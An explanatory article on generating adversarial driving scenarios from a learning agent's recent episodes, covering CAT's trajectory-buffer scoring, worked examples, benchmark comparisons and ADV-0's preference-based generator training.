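# Adversarial scenario generation from a learning agent's recent episodes

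## What does it mean to generate scenarios from an agent's recent episodes?

Adversarial scenario generation is a training method in which one program builds difficult situations for another program to learn from. In the version based on recent episodes, the first program reads records of what the learner has just done, looks for a weakness, and designs the next situation around it, so the situations change as the learner improves. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Researchers have developed it furthest in simulated driving, where the learner controls a car and other traffic creates the difficulty.

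### A car that fails at cut-ins

A simulated car might drive well on an open road but hit any vehicle that cuts in, or suddenly moves into its lane. The software that drives the car is the agent, which driving papers also call the ego vehicle or the defender. At every time step, the agent receives a state, which describes its situation, and responds with an action, which consists of steering and throttle or brake. The policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that turns states into actions. In current work the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters, $\theta$. The scenario is everything about the drive that the agent does not control, including the map, the starting positions and the movements of other road users.

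An episode is one drive, from the start until the car arrives, crashes or runs out of time. A trajectory is the full record of an episode's states, actions and rewards. A transition is a single step of that record, $(s_t, a_t, r_t, s_{t+1})$, made up of the state, the action, the reward and the next state.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, trained their car in MetaDrive, an open-source driving simulator. There the car earns a point for each metre of progress, loses 1 point for hitting another vehicle and loses 10 for leaving the road. The return adds up the rewards of an episode:

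$$G_0 = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a long overview of the field, gives an example in which a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 when $\gamma$ is 0.99. Suppose a car's route is 80 metres long, another vehicle cuts in after 20 metres, and a crash ends the episode. Without discounting, a car that crashes gets about 19 points and a car that brakes in time gets about 80. Nearly all of the difference comes from the rest of the route, which the crashed car never drove.

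Learning means changing $\theta$ to increase the expected return, $J$. Algorithms differ in what experience they can learn from. An on-policy algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) needs episodes from the current policy, so it gathers a batch, updates the policy and throws the batch away. It learns from the cut-in crash during only one round of updates. An off-policy algorithm can also learn from actions that another policy chose, including older versions of the agent or a human demonstrator. TD3 and SAC, the two most common off-policy algorithms in this literature, save transitions and reuse them, so the agent may still be learning from the half-second before the crash thousands of updates later.

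### Why recorded traffic is a poor teacher

Replaying real traffic around the car is the obvious way to teach it, but would rarely show it a dangerous cut-in because they hardly ever occur. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs from the robotaxi company Waymo for unusual and demanding situations, with cut-ins as one of 11 categories. Automatic rules kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%, and human reviewers then threw out most of that, leaving about 0.03% of the logs. Even the remaining situations only demand care, and few are near a collision.

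Rarity wastes simulation time and also makes learning noisier. A learning algorithm improves the policy by following a gradient, the direction of change in $\theta$ that raises the objective, and it estimates this gradient by averaging over a batch of samples. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, consider the case where ordinary driving contributes nothing to the gradient on average, so ordinary samples add only noise. They prove that the variance of the estimate is then at least $1/p$ times what it would be if the algorithm counted only the critical samples, where $p$ is the critical samples' share of all samples. If that share were Waymo's 0.03%, the factor would be about 3,300.

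The figure gives only a rough sense of the problem's scale, because the proof also assumes that gradients are equally large for critical and ordinary samples. Liu and Feng expect this to hold approximately at the start of training, when the network's parameters are still random. They also observe, without relying on this assumption, that a car has fewer dangerous moments as it gets safer, so its remaining faults become harder to learn from.

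One remedy is to prepare a set of dangerous scenarios in advance and mix them into training. That deals with rarity, but the set stays the same while the agent changes. Zhang and colleagues warn that the policy can overfit such a set, learning to handle its scenarios while still failing on hazards outside it. A car that has practised on a few hundred cut-ins from the left may brake for all of them and still hit a vehicle that cuts in from the right. A fixed set also wastes training, because scenarios that once defeated the agent become easy, as Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Attacks to Curricula*. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), which introduces a training system named ADV-0, adds that as an agent improves, its failures move towards ever less common traffic behaviour. A generator that never changes will seldom produce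 that behaviour.

### The max-min objective

The alternative is to let the difficulty follow the agent. Zhang and colleagues write the goal as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}}\ J(\pi, f)$$

Here $f$ describes how the traffic behaves, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of behaviours that count as plausible. For any given policy, the generator (the procedure or model that produces adversarial scenarios) picks the plausible behaviour that gives the agent the lowest expected return. The agent then picks the policy for which this lowest return is highest.

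Most driving systems start from a base scenario, a recorded piece of traffic that the generator alters. Mei and colleagues put this into the notation, with $\phi$ for the base scenario, $\phi'$ for the altered one and $\psi$ for the parameters of the generator $\mathcal{G}$:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{\psi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \mathcal{P},\ \phi' \sim \mathcal{G}_\psi(\cdot \mid \phi)}\left[J(\pi_\theta, \phi')\right]$$

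Because of the expectation over $\phi$, the generator has to make traffic harder on whatever road the sampling distribution $\mathcal{P}$ supplies, rather than repeatedly sending the agent back to the worst junction in the collection.

The objective would be nearly useless if it weren't restricted to plausible traffic. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes how an aggressive search for collisions can produce vehicles that spin on the spot or make physically impossible turns to reach the car. Practising against such vehicles doesn't prepare the agent for anything it will meet. Most generators therefore use a prior, a model of ordinary behaviour learned from recorded data, and stay close to what is likely under that model.

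Plausible traffic can still leave the agent no safe way through, as when a lorry merges the way real lorries do and closes the only gap. Mei and colleagues call a scenario solvable if at least one policy could get through it safely, that is, if $\max_{\pi \in \Pi} J(\pi, \phi') \geq \delta_{\text{safe}}$, where $\Pi$ is the set of all policies and $\delta_{\text{safe}}$ is a minimum acceptable return. In an unsolvable scenario, every action leads to much the same penalty, so the return gives almost no information about which action was better.

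### The loop in five steps

The max-min problem is usually too hard to solve directly because physical simulators are generally not differentiable, and even when they are, gradients propagate poorly through hundreds of time steps. Working systems instead alternate between the maximization and the minimization. The procedure below follows the outline of CAT, the method of Zhang and colleagues, using the cut-in as the example.

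1. Run an episode. The agent drives through a base scenario. On the first visit the other vehicles can simply repeat their recorded movements.
2. Store the trajectory. The car's path goes into the trajectory buffer, the store of the agent's latest trajectories, under the label of that base scenario.
3. Build a scenario against the stored behaviour. The generator compares the stored paths with possible movements of another vehicle, the adversary, and selects one that is plausible and leads to a conflict. If the stored paths show the car holding its speed in the middle lane, a cut-in three seconds into the drive may do.
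4. Train on it. The simulator resets to the same road with the adversary's new movement, the agent drives, and the learning algorithm updates the policy from the result.
5. Repeat. The drive in step 4 was itself an episode, so its trajectory enters the buffer and pushes out the oldest one.

After enough rounds, the agent learns to brake when another car cuts in. The stored paths then include this braking, so the old cut-in path no longer intersects them. The generator has to select a different scenario, perhaps one in which a vehicle ahead stops without warning.

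Step 3 uses the stored paths in place of the agent. Simulating the current policy against every candidate movement would take far too much computation during training, because each scenario has dozens of candidates. The drawback of using stored paths is staleness, the mismatch between what the agent did in a stored episode and what it would do now.

### Trajectory buffer and replay buffer

An off-policy agent stores its past transitions in a replay buffer. *Repetition as Reinforcement* (2026) describes the standard arrangement for TD3 and SAC, in which the algorithm adds transitions one at a time and samples from them to train both the policy and the network that estimates future return. The replay buffer is easy to confuse with the scenario generator's store because every episode goes into both.

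| | Trajectory buffer | Replay buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Whole paths of the car, sorted by base scenario | Single transitions from many scenarios, mixed together |
| Read by | The generator | The agent's learning algorithm |
| Use | Estimating how the agent will drive | Updating the policy |
| With an on-policy agent | Still necessary | Absent; a temporary batch takes its place |
| Effect of old entries | Scenarios target behaviour that the agent no longer shows | The agent learns from traffic that the generator no longer produces |

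ADV-0 stores the paths it uses to generate scenarios separately from the data it uses to train the agent. After each drive, it adds the car's path to a queue for that base scenario, which keeps only the latest five paths. The transitions from the drive go into a replay buffer if the agent learns off-policy, or into a batch that the algorithm empties after the update if the agent learns on-policy. Each base scenario needs its own queue because the generator checks whether two paths cross, and a path from one map has no meaning on another. A replay buffer can mix transitions from different scenarios because each transition includes its own state.

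Old entries cause different problems in the replay buffer and the trajectory buffer. Off-policy algorithms can learn from actions that an earlier policy chose, but a transition in the replay buffer also records how the traffic responded at the time, and an updated generator may make the traffic respond differently. ADV-0 therefore limits the size of its replay buffer so that most transitions come from the current adversary or a recent one. This limit doesn't help with the trajectory buffer, where the record of the agent's behavior goes out of date.

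### Open-loop and closed-loop generation

Open-loop generation makes all adversarial scenarios once, before training, without using the learning agent's behaviour. Closed-loop generation makes them during training, based on how the agent drives. Zhang and colleagues compared the two. In their open-loop version, the adversary moves against the path in the original recording, and in the closed-loop version it moves against paths the agent has recently driven. The difference matters whenever the agent drives differently from the person in the recording. If the agent is slower, an open-loop adversary may cut in where the human driver would have been, well ahead of the agent's car, in which case the agent learns nothing.

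*Lamarck's Driving School* (2026) treats log replay, staged curricula and adversarial training as versions of one learning problem that differ mainly in the distribution of training scenarios. In open-loop generation, that distribution is set before the first update. In closed-loop generation, it depends on the trajectory buffer, which depends on the policy, which changes with every update. Training is therefore non-stationary, because the agent's own learning keeps changing the distribution it learns from.

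In driving research, "closed loop" can also describe a simulation in which the car and the traffic react to each other during the episode. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) uses the term in this sense. Its adversary replans at every time step in response to the car, but it is used to test a finished planner, and no agent learns from the result. In CAT, the adversary follows a path that the generator set before the episode began. CAT's generation is closed-loop in the other sense, because the next path depends on how the agent drove.

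### Origins

Training against a learning opponent reached deep reinforcement learning through robotics. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained two policies together on simulated bodies such as a one-legged hopper. The protagonist moved the hopper's joints, while the adversary pushed against its foot and received the negative of the protagonist's reward. Training alternated between the two policies, holding one fixed while the other improved. This method can also leave the policies cycling without making progress.

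Pinto and colleagues warned that a protagonist can overfit to a fixed adversary, and that an adversary with too much force can make the task impossible. Both warnings recur in the later driving work. Their adversary learned from episodes that both policies had just played and chose a new push at every time step, so it did not need stored trajectories.

Ma and colleagues brought adversarial reinforcement learning to driving in 2018, in a single traffic scenario, and Wachi followed in 2019 with several learning vehicles. Extending this to recorded traffic took longer, partly because training requires thousands of episodes and a leading generator of the time needed two to three minutes per scenario. In 2023, CAT was fast enough to generate scenarios while the agent trained. Nie and colleagues then made the balance between realism and aggression adjustable, so that training could start with mild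 traffic and progress to more aggressive traffic. ADV-0 also trains the generator, updating it at regular intervals during the agent's training to favour the movements that would most reduce the current agent's return.

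## How does a buffer of recent trajectories become a new scenario?

In CAT, Zhang and colleagues use a traffic model to propose 32 paths for the adversary, then score each one. A path scores well if it is fairly ordinary and, judging by the agent's recent drives on the same road, would probably lead to a collision. Later systems reused much of this design. ADV-0 also chooses from 32 candidates, and Stoler, Navarro and colleagues built *SEAL* (2025) partly from CAT's code.

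### From the lowest return to the most probable collision

The max-min objective requires finding the plausible traffic that gives the agent the lowest return. Zhang and colleagues reformulate this as finding the adversary's most probable path, given that the scene ends in a collision.

Let $X$ stand for what the generator knows at the start, namely the map and the first second of everyone's movement. $Y^{\text{ego}}$ is the agent's path over the next eight seconds, and $Y^{\text{adv}}$ is the adversary's. The first proposition in the paper is

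$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} J(\pi, f) \iff \max_{Y^{\text{adv}}} \sum_{Y^{\text{ego}} \sim \mathcal{Y}(\pi)} P(Y^{\text{ego}}, Y^{\text{adv}} \mid \text{collision}, X)$$

where $\mathcal{Y}(\pi)$ is the set of paths that the current policy might drive. The proof assumes that the agent always heads for its destination and that any collision ends the episode. Without a collision, the agent then finishes the route and collects all the reward for progress, which is the most it can get. Only a collision can lower the return, so the minimization becomes a search for the most probable adversary path that hits the agent.

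This equivalence is looser than the symbol suggests. The proof treats the return as having two levels, but an early crash lowers the return more than a late one. On the 80-metre route from the cut-in example, a crash after 20 metres lowers it by 61 points and a crash after 75 metres by 6, but both count equally as collisions. A movement that forces the agent off the road without contact also lowers the return, but it isn't counted at all.

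In exchange, the new objective includes the prior, so if two paths are equally likely to hit the agent, the more ordinary one scores higher. The original objective would score them equally as long as both belonged to the plausible set $\mathcal{F}$.

### The three factors

The joint probability is still too hard to compute, so Zhang and colleagues split it up. Bayes' theorem turns the probability of two paths given a collision into the probability of a collision given the two paths, multiplied by the probability of the paths themselves:

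$$P(Y^{\text{ego}}, Y^{\text{adv}} \mid \text{collision}, X) \propto P(\text{collision} \mid Y^{\text{ego}}, Y^{\text{adv}})\; P(Y^{\text{ego}}, Y^{\text{adv}} \mid X)$$

The proportionality sign hides a division by the overall probability of a collision, which is the same for every pair of paths and so doesn't affect the ranking. $X$ drops out of the collision term because two vehicles either overlap or don't, whatever came before. The chain rule of probability then splits the last term in two:

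$$P(Y^{\text{ego}}, Y^{\text{adv}} \mid \text{collision}, X) \propto \underbrace{P(Y^{\text{adv}} \mid X)}_{\text{prior}}\; \underbrace{P(Y^{\text{ego}} \mid Y^{\text{adv}}, X)}_{\text{agent's path}}\; \underbrace{P(\text{collision} \mid Y^{\text{ego}}, Y^{\text{adv}})}_{\text{collision likelihood}}$$

Zhang and colleagues also assume that the agent's path depends on the adversary's but not the other way round. The factorization is valid without this assumption, because the chain rule holds for any two events. But if the adversary reacted to the agent, the generator couldn't fix the adversary's path in advance and interpret the middle factor as the agent's response to it. CAT satisfies the assumption because its adversary never reacts to the agent.

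For the prior, CAT uses DenseTNT, a neural network trained on recorded traffic to forecast vehicle motion. DenseTNT predicts a vehicle's possible endpoints and the probability of each, and each candidate path is assigned the probability of its endpoint. Many motion forecasting models have been published, so another could replace DenseTNT, and nobody has to describe each junction by hand.

To compute the collision likelihood, CAT places a rectangle the size of each vehicle on each path and finds the first time step $k$ at which the rectangles overlap. The likelihood is $\alpha^k$ with $\alpha = 0.99$, or zero if they never overlap. Each step lasts a tenth of a second, so a collision after one second has a likelihood of 0.90 and one at the end of the eight seconds has 0.45. Zhang and colleagues justify the decay on the grounds that the traffic model's predictions become less certain further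 into the future. The decay also restores some of what the proof left out, because the agent misses more of its route when it crashes early.

### Why CAT uses the agent's own paths

The middle factor, the agent's path, is the hardest to estimate. Some existing forecasters, such as M2I, predict how a vehicle will move given the path of another. But M2I learned from human drivers, and a half-trained policy may wander in its lane or brake for no reason. Zhang and colleagues expected this mismatch to cause a severe bias, and they tested M2I as an alternative by turning it into a scenario generator. It caused a collision with a trained agent in 19% of test scenes. The same agent collided in 14% of the scenes when the recorded traffic was unchanged, so the attack had very little effect.

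M2I also did badly against a car that repeated the human driver's recorded path, hitting it in 47% of scenes, compared with 91% for CAT. Unhuman driving can't explain that result. A forecaster has to allow for everything a driver might do at a junction, whereas the adversary has to hit the car on the one path it actually takes.

CAT therefore replaces the forecast with the agent's last $N$ trajectories in the same base scenario, and Zhang and colleagues set $N$ to 5. Each stored path $j$ has a weight $w_j$, the probability that the policy would choose that sequence of actions:

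$$w_j = \prod_k \pi(a_k \mid s_k)$$

The sum over five stored paths approximates the sum over all paths the policy might drive. This assumes that the agent would drive the same paths whichever candidate it met.

### Scoring the candidates

With $p_i$ for the prior probability of candidate $i$, and $k_{ij}$ for the step at which it first hits stored path $j$, the score is

$$S_i = p_i \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j\, \alpha^{k_{ij}}$$

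and a pair that never collides adds zero. With 32 candidates and five stored paths, CAT checks 160 pairs and then takes the candidate with the highest score.

Zhang and colleagues took their base scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of recorded traffic, and kept scenes of about nine seconds with two vehicles labelled as objects of interest. The agent drives one of them and the other becomes the adversary. The remaining vehicles only manoeuvre to avoid hitting one another.

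As the agent drives the new scenario, CAT multiplies together the probabilities of the agent's actions, then stores the finished path in the buffer with the product as its weight.

Zhang and colleagues restrict each scenario to one adversary, reasoning that most accidents involve two road users. The results still vary considerably from scene to scene. In their published examples, a car that went straight in the recording turns left across the junction, a gentle lane change becomes sudden, and a car on a motorway brakes hard for no visible reason.

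There is much less variety within a single scene, because choosing the highest-scoring candidate gives the same result until the buffer changes. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Adv-BMT*, had CAT produce six adversarial paths for each of 500 scenes and found the six practically identical. CAT also has no stated rule for a scene in which none of the 32 candidates touches any stored path. All the scores are then zero, and the agent will probably have an uneventful drive whichever candidate the program picks.

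### A worked example

Suppose the buffer contains only two paths for a stretch of road. On path 1 (weight 0.6), the agent maintains its speed. On path 2 (weight 0.4), it starts more slowly. DenseTNT generates three candidate paths for the car in the next lane.

| Candidate | Prior | Hits path 1 | Hits path 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stays in its lane | 0.5 | never | never | 0 |
| B: cuts in after two seconds | 0.3 | step 20 | never | $0.3 \times 0.6 \times 0.99^{20} \approx 0.147$ |
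| C: cuts in after one second and slows down | 0.2 | step 10 | step 30 | $0.2 \times (0.6 \times 0.99^{10} + 0.4 \times 0.99^{30}) \approx 0.168$ |

C scores highest because it hits the agent on both paths. B is more likely than C under the prior, and if the buffer held only path 1, B would score 0.245 and C 0.181. A is the most ordinary behaviour, but it endangers nobody.

The agent now trains against C. After some updates it learns to brake early, let the other car in and speed up again. The next time this base scenario comes up, that drive enters the buffer as path 3 and pushes out path 1. Suppose path 3's weight is also 0.6. C doesn't touch the agent on path 3, so only path 2 contributes to C's score, which falls to $0.2 \times 0.4 \times 0.99^{30} \approx 0.059$. But speeding up again brings the agent level with B just as B cuts in, and they collide at step 25. B scores $0.3 \times 0.6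 \times 0.99^{25} \approx 0.140$ and becomes the next scenario.

Only the buffer changed; the candidates and their priors stayed the same. All adaptation in CAT works this way. DenseTNT is frozen, so it produces much the same 32 paths for a given scene throughout training. Zhang and colleagues trained on 400 scenes, which limits the agent to about 12,800 adversary paths in total.

### Weights when the policy is deterministic

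The weights in the example assume a policy that samples its actions from a distribution. Zhang and colleagues trained their agents with TD3, whose policy is deterministic, meaning it always returns the same action for a given state. The formula for $w_j$ has no obvious meaning for such a policy, and they give no separate rule for this case.

The simplest solution is to weight all stored paths equally, since the policy was certain of each action it took. ADV-0 does this for every learning algorithm, deterministic or not, by taking a plain average over the five paths. In the example, equal weights give B a score of 0.123 and C a score of 0.164, so C still has the highest score. B would score higher than C only if path 1 had more than about 70% of the total weight.

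Computing the weights from the probability of the random noise that TD3 adds to its actions for exploration during training would work badly. A full drive has 80 steps with two actions each, so each weight would be a product of 160 factors, and small differences would compound. If the noise is Gaussian, chance alone would make one path's product more than 5,000 times another's in about half of all pairs. A single path would then determine the score, and a buffer of five would be little better than a buffer of one. The same calculation applies to stochastic policies with Gaussian actions, which include most PPO agents in driving, so equal weights seem safer there too.

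### Does it hit the agent?

Zhang and colleagues tested the generator on 100 scenes against three drivers that did not learn during the test. One replayed the human driver's recorded path. Another followed the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard set of rules for keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The third was a policy trained by reinforcement learning on recorded traffic. STRIVE, the strongest competing generator, starts from a compressed description of the whole traffic scene and adjusts it by gradient descent until the scene produces a collision.

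| Generator | Recorded path | Rule-based driver (IDM) | Trained policy | Seconds per scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (recorded traffic) | 0% | 34% | 14% | – |
| M2I, adapted | 47% | 41% | 19% | 0.41 |
| STRIVE | 85% | 82% | 66% | 153.10 |
| CAT, $N=1$ | 91% | 71% | 62% | 0.66 |
| CAT, $N=5$ | 91% | 86% | 69% | 3.34 |

Storing more paths makes no difference against the driver that replays the recorded path, because it does the same thing every time. The success rate rises from 71% to 86% against the rule-based driver and from 62% to 69% against the trained policy. With only 100 scenes, each rate has a standard error of about 4 or 5 percentage points, so the first gain is probably real, but the second could easily be chance, as could CAT's small lead over STRIVE.

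In the first row of the table, the rule-based driver crashed in a third of the scenes without any attack, so some of the crashes in the 86% would have happened anyway. The crashes without an attack presumably happen because recorded vehicles can't respond to a car that drives differently from the original one.

Later tests found lower rates. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* reports that CAT hit the recorded path in 90% of scenes, but a rule-based driver in only 43% and a trained policy in 37%. The test gave CAT one reference drive per scene, so the comparable figures are the 71% and 62% for $N=1$. Part of the gap comes from differences between the drivers. The rule-based driver in this test crashed in 19% of unaltered scenes, compared with 34% in the original test, so it was already harder to hit. Liu and colleagues obtained 47% on 500 random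 scenes, where the neighbouring vehicle may often have had no ordinary way of reaching the agent.

CAT's performance relative to other generators has held up better than its absolute hit rates. In the ADV-0 test, it hit the trained policy in 37% of scenes, about the same as SEAL (38%) and well above KING (21%), a 2022 generator that uses gradient descent. A crude rule that steers the adversary into the agent's way hit the same policy in 70% of scenes, so restricting CAT to ordinary movements greatly reduces its hits.

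### Starting from the collision

CAT can succeed only if one of its 32 candidates crosses the agent's path. Liu and colleagues' generator, Adv-BMT, avoids this dependence by choosing the collision first and then working out how the adversary got there. Like CAT, it uses the agent's recent drives during training. It picks a random moment at least one second into a stored path and a random angle of impact, then calculates where the adversary must be at that moment. It sets the adversary's speed by adding a random offset to the agent's.

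A neural network trained to predict traffic forwards and backwards in time then reconstructs the adversary's movement backwards in half-second steps. At each step it chooses one of 1,089 combinations of acceleration and turning rate. Simple rules discard paths that turn too sharply or on which the adversary hardly moves and waits for the agent.

In the 500-scene comparison, Adv-BMT produced a collision in every scene, and the collisions in a single scene could differ in timing and direction. Its adversary also hit other traffic on the way in 39% of cases, compared with 27% for CAT. The two methods use the prior differently. CAT ranks whole paths by how ordinary they are, but there may be no ordinary path that leads to a crash. Adv-BMT requires a crash and uses its traffic model to find a reasonable path to it, which may not exist in some scenes.

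### Why the generator has to be fast

Closed-loop training needs a new scenario for every episode. The ADV-0 experiments reran CAT's training for a million simulation steps. A nine-second scene has at most 90 steps, so a run of that length needs at least 11,000 episodes. Generating that many scenarios would take almost 20 days at STRIVE's 153 seconds per scene, compared with about two hours at CAT's 0.66 seconds.

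CAT is this fast because it computes so little. After DenseTNT produces the candidates, CAT only has to check rectangles for overlap along 160 pairs of paths. STRIVE has to simulate the traffic step by step on an image of the map, and repeat this each time it adjusts the scene.

The 3.34 seconds for $N=5$ would bring CAT's own total to about ten hours, but training seems to take less time than that. The ADV-0 rerun took four hours in all, or about 1.3 seconds per episode for driving, learning and generation together. Zhang and colleagues don't break down the 3.34 seconds, but it is almost exactly five times the figure for $N=1$, as one would expect if the agent had to drive five times before each attack in the test. During training, the agent has already done those drives, so the buffer can supply them without any extra driving.

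STRIVE's speed disadvantage may also be smaller than the original test suggested. Liu and colleagues measured 9.53 seconds per scene for STRIVE, 2.36 for SEAL, 0.80 for CAT and 0.74 for their own generator, Adv-BMT. STRIVE's time had fallen by a factor of 16 since the original test, and faster hardware can't explain the drop because CAT's time hardly changed. At 9.53 seconds per scene, a training run would need about 29 hours of generation, which is slow but feasible. However, Liu and colleagues trained each agent with eight random seeds to get reliable averages, which would take about ten days with STRIVE. They used only CAT and Adv-BMT in closed-loop training because the other generators were too slow.

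A laboratory could also run many copies of a slow generator in parallel. To match one scenario every 1.3 seconds, it would need seven or eight copies of STRIVE on the newer timing and nearly 120 on the older one. Each scenario would also arrive late, because at the speed of the ADV-0 rerun the agent trains for more than 10,000 further steps in 153 seconds, though the paths in CAT's buffer are often older than that.

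The same constraint has kept diffusion models from being used to generate scenarios during training, although they produce some of the most realistic traffic. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many passes through a network, and Nie and colleagues judged in 2025 that this was still too slow.

The generators that came before CAT had limits besides speed. KING decides how to change the traffic by passing gradients back through the vehicles' movement, so it needs a mathematical model of that movement, which an agent trained by trial and error may not have. CausalAF needs a person to draw a cause-and-effect graph for each kind of scene, and it was tested on three kinds. CAT needs only a record of where the agent drove, so it works with any learning algorithm.

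## How can the generator itself learn from the agent's recent episodes?

CAT's traffic model is frozen, so as the agent improves, its remaining weaknesses eventually lie in movements that the model hardly ever generates. Longer candidate lists would help only slowly. If candidates were independent random draws, a movement with a 1-in-50 chance per draw would appear in about half of all lists of 32, but one with a 1-in-1,000 chance would appear in only 3%.

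ADV-0 therefore trains the traffic model as well. It starts from the same DenseTNT network and adjusts its parameters so that movements that worsen the current agent's performance appear more often among the candidates. The agent's recent drives determine which movements those are. The method needs an estimate of how much each candidate would worsen the agent's performance, and a learning rule that uses these estimates to update the network.

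### Scoring an attack by the agent's return

CAT scores a path by how likely it is to cause a collision. ADV-0 scores it by the return the agent would still collect, which it estimates from the agent's stored paths for that base scenario. If the agent has never driven in that scenario, it first drives once through the recorded traffic to give the generator one path to start from. Later drives are in adversarial traffic, so the stored paths gradually come to include the agent's defensive manoeuvres.

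To evaluate a candidate, the program lays it over a stored path and adds up the points the car would earn, at 1 point per metre of progress. Counting stops when the car has covered 95% of the route, which adds 10 points, or when it overlaps with the adversary, which costs 10. It also stops, at a cost of 10, if the car strays more than 10 metres sideways from its lane. The proxy return $\hat{J}$ is the average over the $N$ stored paths, with $N = 5$:

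$$\hat{J}(Y^{\text{adv}}) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} R_{\text{proxy}}(Y_i^{\text{ego}}, Y^{\text{adv}})$$

A lower proxy return means a stronger attack. As in CAT, the program doesn't have to run the simulator. The proxy leaves out one part of the real reward, a speed bonus of 0.1 times the car's speed at every step. If speed is in metres per second, this bonus is about as large as the progress reward, since a step lasts a tenth of a second. The estimates are then too low, but their order should change little, because a car that makes more progress also gets a larger bonus.

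The candidates from the CAT example show how the two scores differ. Suppose the agent finishes the 80-metre route on both stored paths if nothing hits it. On path 1 it covers a metre per step, and on path 2 it starts more slowly and has covered 20 metres by step 30. A new candidate, D, is a car that stops near the end of the route, where the agent hits it after 75 metres on either path.

| Candidate | Return on path 1 | Return on path 2 | Proxy return |
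|---|---|---|---|
| A: stays in its lane | 86 | 86 | 86 |
| B: cuts in after two seconds | 10 | 86 | 48 |
| C: cuts in after one second and slows down | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| D: stops near the end of the route | 65 | 65 | 65 |

C ranks as the strongest attack under both CAT and ADV-0, but the two methods rank B and D in opposite orders. With equal weights for the two paths and equal priors, CAT would score D at 0.46 and B at 0.41, because D hits the agent on both paths. ADV-0 ranks B above D because the agent loses most of the route when B hits it, even though B does so on only one path.

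### The distribution the generator aims for

To keep the traffic plausible, ADV-0 balances the agent's losses against distance from the original traffic model. Let $\mathcal{G}_\psi$ be the generator in training, $\mathcal{G}_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the original DenseTNT, and $\bar{J}(\psi)$ the agent's average return against the paths that the generator proposes. The objective is

$$\min_{\psi}\ \Big(\bar{J}(\psi) + \tau\, D_{\text{KL}}(\mathcal{G}_\psi \,\|\, \mathcal{G}_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

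The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The temperature $\tau$ sets the price of moving. A single distribution minimizes this objective:

$$\mathcal{G}^*(Y \mid X) = \frac{1}{Z(X)}\, \mathcal{G}_{\text{ref}}(Y \mid X)\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{J(\pi_\theta, Y)}{\tau}\right)$$

$\mathcal{G}^*$ weights each path by its prior probability times a factor that grows as the agent's return falls. A path with zero prior probability stays at zero, however much damage it would do. Dividing by the partition function $Z$, the sum of these weights over all possible paths, makes the probabilities add up to 1. $\mathcal{G}^*$ minimizes the objective because the objective equals $\tau D_{\text{KL}}(\mathcal{G}_\psi \| \mathcal{G}^*) - \tau \log Z$. The second term doesn't depend on the generator, and the first is never negative and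 is zero only when the generator matches $\mathcal{G}^*$.

Nobody can compute $Z$, because it covers every path a vehicle might take. When ADV-0 needs an attack for the next episode, it settles for the 32 candidates and picks one at random with softmax probabilities:

$$P(Y_k) = \frac{\exp(-\hat{J}(Y_k)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{32} \exp(-\hat{J}(Y_j)/\tau)}$$

This formula no longer includes the prior, on the assumption that likely paths should already appear more often among the candidates. That is only roughly true, because DenseTNT outputs a list of distinct paths, with near-duplicates filtered out, so an ordinary movement can't appear many times. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* therefore describes the step as resampling from a finite set and does not claim to sample exactly from $\mathcal{G}^*$.

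A high temperature spreads the probability more evenly across the candidates. At $\tau = 40$, ADV-0 would pick C 59% of the time, B 20%, D 13% and A 8%. ADV-0 actually uses 0.1 for this step, which makes one candidate about 22,000 times as likely as another when their returns differ by one point. With returns on that scale, the softmax would nearly always pick the path that is worst for the agent. But the paper's temperature experiments showed a difference between 0.1 and values near zero, so the program probably rescales returns before this step.

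### Learning from pairs of attacks

Softmax sampling still depends on what the network proposes. To change the proposals, ADV-0 trains the generator with an adapted form of direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 to train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. ADV-0 needs no human judges because it compares two paths in the same scene and labels the one with the lower proxy return as preferred. It does not use ordinary reinforcement learning with the agent's losses as the reward, because gradients for whole trajectories are very noisy and a generator in a zero-sum contest tends to collapse onto a single kind of attack.

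The derivation starts by solving the formula for $\mathcal{G}^*$ for the return:

$$-J(\pi_\theta, Y) = \tau \log \frac{\mathcal{G}^*(Y \mid X)}{\mathcal{G}_{\text{ref}}(Y \mid X)} + \tau \log Z(X)$$

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired contests, then converts two scores into the probability that one side wins. If $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores, the first side wins with probability $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$. Here the score of a path is $-J$. Both paths belong to the same scene and therefore share the same $Z$, which cancels in the subtraction. That removes the one quantity nobody could compute. The trainable generator then takes the place of $\mathcal{G}^*$. Write $h(Y) = \log \mathcal{G}_\psi(Y \mid X) - \log \mathcal{G}_{\text{ref}}(Y \mid X)$ for the change in a path's log-probability since training began. The loss for a preferred path $Y_w$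 and a rejected path $Y_l$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that $Y_w$ wins:

$$\mathcal{L}(Y_w, Y_l) = \log\!\left(1 + e^{-\tau\,[h(Y_w) - h(Y_l)]}\right)$$

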